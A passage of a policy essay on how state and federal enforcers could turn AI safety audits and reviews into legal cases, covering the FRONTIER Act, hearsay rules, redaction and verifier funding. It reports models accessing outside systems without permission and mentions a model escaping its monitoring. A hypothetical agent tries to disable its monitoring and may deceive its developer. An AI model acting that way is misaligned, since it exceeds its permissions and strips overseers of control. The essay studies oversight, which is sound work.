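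A finding from an earlier review is easier to check. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence. Any enforcer could verify the miscount from the survey responses and decide whether it was a material falsehood or an honest mistake.

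Most of METR's conclusions are less useful to a prosecutor because they are about the size of a risk, while the statutes mostly concern whether a company kept its promises, reported an incident or told the truth. Companies' own claims can be just as hard to test in court. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated," a claim a prosecutor could hardly prove false.

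Cotra (2026), who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. She wants outside investigators to produce more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can form their own views instead of relying on the investigators' judgment. Enforcers could then search the published evidence for facts that matter under their own laws, even if the investigators were studying a different question.

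### The FRONTIER Act's two routes

The FRONTIER Act would send evidence to enforcers by two main routes, one for routine audits and assessments and one for emergencies.

The first route begins with the annual compliance audit. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, a large developer would publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the Under Secretary for AI Security, the US attorney general and every state attorney general who had opted in. The developer would also have to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, but the US and state attorneys general would have only the version available to the public.

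The independent verification organizations that assess very large developers would report at least every six months. They would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The public would again get a redacted version.

A state that thought the redactions went too far could ask the Under Secretary to review them. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the full report in private, but the bill gives the state no appeal. The bill also gives the Under Secretary and the US attorney general access to unredacted reports on request, but does not mention the states in that clause. States can opt in to receive the assessment reports, but the bill does not specify which version. An Under Secretary who wanted to protect a developer could interpret this to mean the redacted version and approve the developer's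 redactions.

The second route is the 72-hour referral to the Secretary of Commerce when a verification organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk. States might also learn about such a referral, because the opt-in clause covers "referrals pursuant to subsection (p)," which contains the 72-hour rule. But the rule itself and the summary from Representative Trahan's office name only the Secretary as the recipient. States could also opt in to supplemental reports, which a verification organization must file within seven days of deciding that new information has overturned an earlier favorable assessment. These reports must address whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe.

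So under the second route, states might still know about the danger, but the Secretary would be a chokepoint, because no one else could suspend the model. Congress could reduce this problem without giving that power to 50 states. It could require the verification organization to notify the Secretary, the opted-in states, and the relevant congressional committees at the same time, and require the Secretary to respond in writing within a week. The notice could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The Secretary could still refuse to act, but other officials would know about the refusal and the reasons for it.

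### How a finding becomes a case

An enforcer can use a published finding in three ways, and each needs stronger evidence than the one before.

An enforcer can most easily use a published finding as a lead. A prosecutor can open an inquiry because of a blog post, an anonymous tip or a heavily redacted review. METR's comment about Anthropic's monitoring would be enough to open one.

A finding can also help justify a subpoena. Courts usually require little justification. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated." But a specific finding makes it harder for a company to call the subpoena a fishing expedition. It would help even more under a rule like the one for national banks, which requires states to gather evidence for a lawsuit before they can demand documents.

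Published findings are hardest to use as evidence at trial. The hearsay rule generally prevents a party from proving a fact by quoting what someone wrote outside court, because the other side cannot cross-examine a document. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) makes an exception for public records. In a civil case, it allows "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation" by a public office, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy.

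The Supreme Court interpreted this exception broadly in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a case about a Navy training plane crash. A Navy investigator had concluded that the pilot probably caused the crash. The Court held that a judge could admit this opinion along with the facts, as long as it was based on a factual investigation and was trustworthy. To assess trustworthiness, judges consider how promptly the investigation began, how skilled the investigator was, whether there was a hearing, and whether the investigator had a motive to distort the result. A judge might exclude a finding from an office under heavy political pressure.

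The exception has two important limits for AI cases:

- It covers public offices, so it might apply to CAISI but would not normally apply to METR or a private auditor. A developer could also argue that a voluntary CAISI test is not a "legally authorized investigation."
- It applies in federal court. California's own exception covers public employees' records of an "act, condition, or event" made at or near the time, and Illinois's leaves out the federal clause on investigative findings. Cases under SB 53 and SB 315 would normally begin in state court.

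A state would therefore often have to call the investigators as witnesses, or use their report to find better evidence. A company's own statements, including its safety framework, incident reports and many internal messages, are usually the simplest evidence to use against it, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements when they are offered against that party.

### Why crash reports stay out of damages suits

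Congress has made some official findings harder to use in court. Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. If a family sues an airline over a crash, the family's lawyers cannot show the jury the NTSB's conclusion about the cause.

One reason is that a jury might adopt the NTSB's conclusion instead of weighing the evidence. Another is that the NTSB relies on airlines and manufacturers for data and technical staff during an investigation. If its conclusions could decide who owed millions of dollars, those companies would have more reason to withhold information or fight over the wording. The rule also keeps investigators from spending their time in court.

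But the NTSB's regulations let lawyers use the separate factual reports that its investigators write, and the investigators can testify about what they saw, though not about their opinions. The ban also covers only damages suits, so it does not clearly prevent a government from using a report to seek a fine.

An AI law could make a similar distinction. State and federal enforcers could use an expert body's findings to seek penalties or court orders, while private plaintiffs would have to prove the cause of their losses separately. Companies would have less to fear from cooperating, but officials could still act on the findings. The drawback is that people harmed by a model would have to pay for their own experts.

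### Secrets, and companies that stop talking

Redaction is the most immediate obstacle to sharing findings. Sometimes it protects the public, because a detailed description of how a model escaped its monitoring could help someone reproduce it. Trade secrets are also a safety concern if, as Anthropic argues, publishing them would speed up its competitors. But the company also has an interest in removing embarrassing facts, and readers cannot easily tell which reason explains a given redaction.

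Anthropic asked its own model, Claude, to review the August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude's review objected that the company had removed one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment. The review said Anthropic could have published an abstracted version instead.

An outside reviewer who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can help. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts of both, so METR could comment on what the company had removed. But a reviewer cannot decide for a prosecutor whether a redacted passage proves a violation.

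States could instead get protected access to the full text. Judges already let opposing lawyers and experts read trade secrets under orders that forbid disclosure. A similar system could let a few trained officials from each state read unredacted audits at a secure site, without copying them. Each state would need to exempt its officials' notes from public records requests. Classified tests would probably have to remain with federal officials, who could publish only the conclusions.

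More readers would still increase the risk of leaks, and companies might respond by disclosing less. Companies provide much of the current evidence voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, invited METR in and can end the arrangement. If METR's next review led to lawsuits from five states, other developers would have a reason not to invite anyone. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring audits and incident reports, and by lowering penalties for companies that report problems promptly. Neither measure would protect the most candid part of METR's work, which goes beyond what the law requires.

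### Who pays the fact-finder?

Under the FRONTIER Act, as in Illinois, a developer would choose and pay its compliance auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The bill is stricter about verification organizations, which would need a license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the organization lost its independence or approved safeguards that turned out to be inadequate, unless the organization had warned about the failure and the developer had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether these organizations were independent.

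Other penalties would be weak. The bill sets fines for developers but not for verification organizations that mislead the government. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an organization only for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The main deterrent would therefore be the threat of losing the license, which only the Under Secretary could revoke.

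Fathom, a group that supports the bill, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who develop better methods and answer for the results. Competition could improve testing if developers, who are the customers, wanted the most accurate verifier, but some would prefer the least demanding one. If a government assigned the verifiers, as AB 1 would have California do with evaluators, and paid them from a fee on the whole industry, they would compete to satisfy the government instead. An official who wanted to protect a company could still assign it a weak verifier.

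### What if the fact-finder is wrong?

If every enforcer relies on one expert body, a single mistake can mislead all of them, as the shared laboratory test did in the Volkswagen case. Political control of that body could also mislead them all. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, and the *Slaughter* decision has since made it harder for Congress to protect members of such bodies from dismissal.

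Several fact-finders would make this less likely. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A single study of several companies lets readers compare them, but any flaw in METR's methods would affect the findings on all four.

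A second look can uncover incidents that a company missed. In July, Anthropic announced three incidents in which its models had accessed other organizations' systems without permission. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had overlooked some transcripts. Anthropic noticed this while assembling files for METR, and then found a fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

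Several reviewers may not be very independent if the same company controls what they all see. It would help if some fact-finders used other sources, such as employees, victims and tests of models already on sale. Publishing the methods and evidence would also let outsiders catch mistakes. Cotra says the Hugging Face investigators published an account of their methods, but not the prompts or code they used.

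A deadline can stop a fact-finder from protecting a company by delaying its report, but a very short one could force investigators to guess. The NTSB usually publishes a short preliminary report within about a month of a crash and takes a year or more to determine the cause. A body investigating AI incidents could do the same, which would give enforcers early leads without presenting them as final.

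### One audit, three decisions

Suppose Congress passes no AI law, and an invented company, Alder AI, has its first Illinois audit in 2028. In its safety framework, Alder promises to "review every monitoring alert within 24 hours." The auditor finds that Alder's monitoring system produced 5,000 alerts in three months. Staff checked 1,000, and another AI model closed the other 4,000 without any person seeing them. Alder publishes the numbers but redacts what the alerts were about, citing cybersecurity.

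| Enforcer | Question under its own law | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois attorney general | Did Alder follow its framework? | Investigates, then sues |
| California attorney general | Did Alder follow its framework, and did it hide an incident? | Drops the first question and investigates the second |
| FTC | Did Alder deceive its customers? | Does nothing |

The Illinois attorney general thinks "review" means review by a person. Her office demands the full audit and Alder's alert logs, which show that 12 of the 4,000 alerts involved an agent trying to disable its monitoring. She sues Alder for breaking its framework and describes the 12 alerts in her complaint.

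California's attorney general has the same audit but thinks a judge would accept automated review, so he does not bring that claim. But when he reads the Illinois complaint, he sees that the 12 alerts might be critical safety incidents, because the agent may have deceived Alder during ordinary work. He learns that Cal OES never received a report and subpoenas the company.

The FTC notices that Alder's website told hospitals its staff checked every alert. This looks like a straightforward deception case, but the FTC's chairman declines to bring it. Illinois or California can still bring a case over the same statement under state consumer law.

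Suppose the auditor failed to notice that 3,500 of the 4,000 alerts were duplicates of ones staff had already checked. Illinois would discover this in the logs and could correct its case before filing. An attorney general who sued based only on the published summary would repeat the auditor's error in court.
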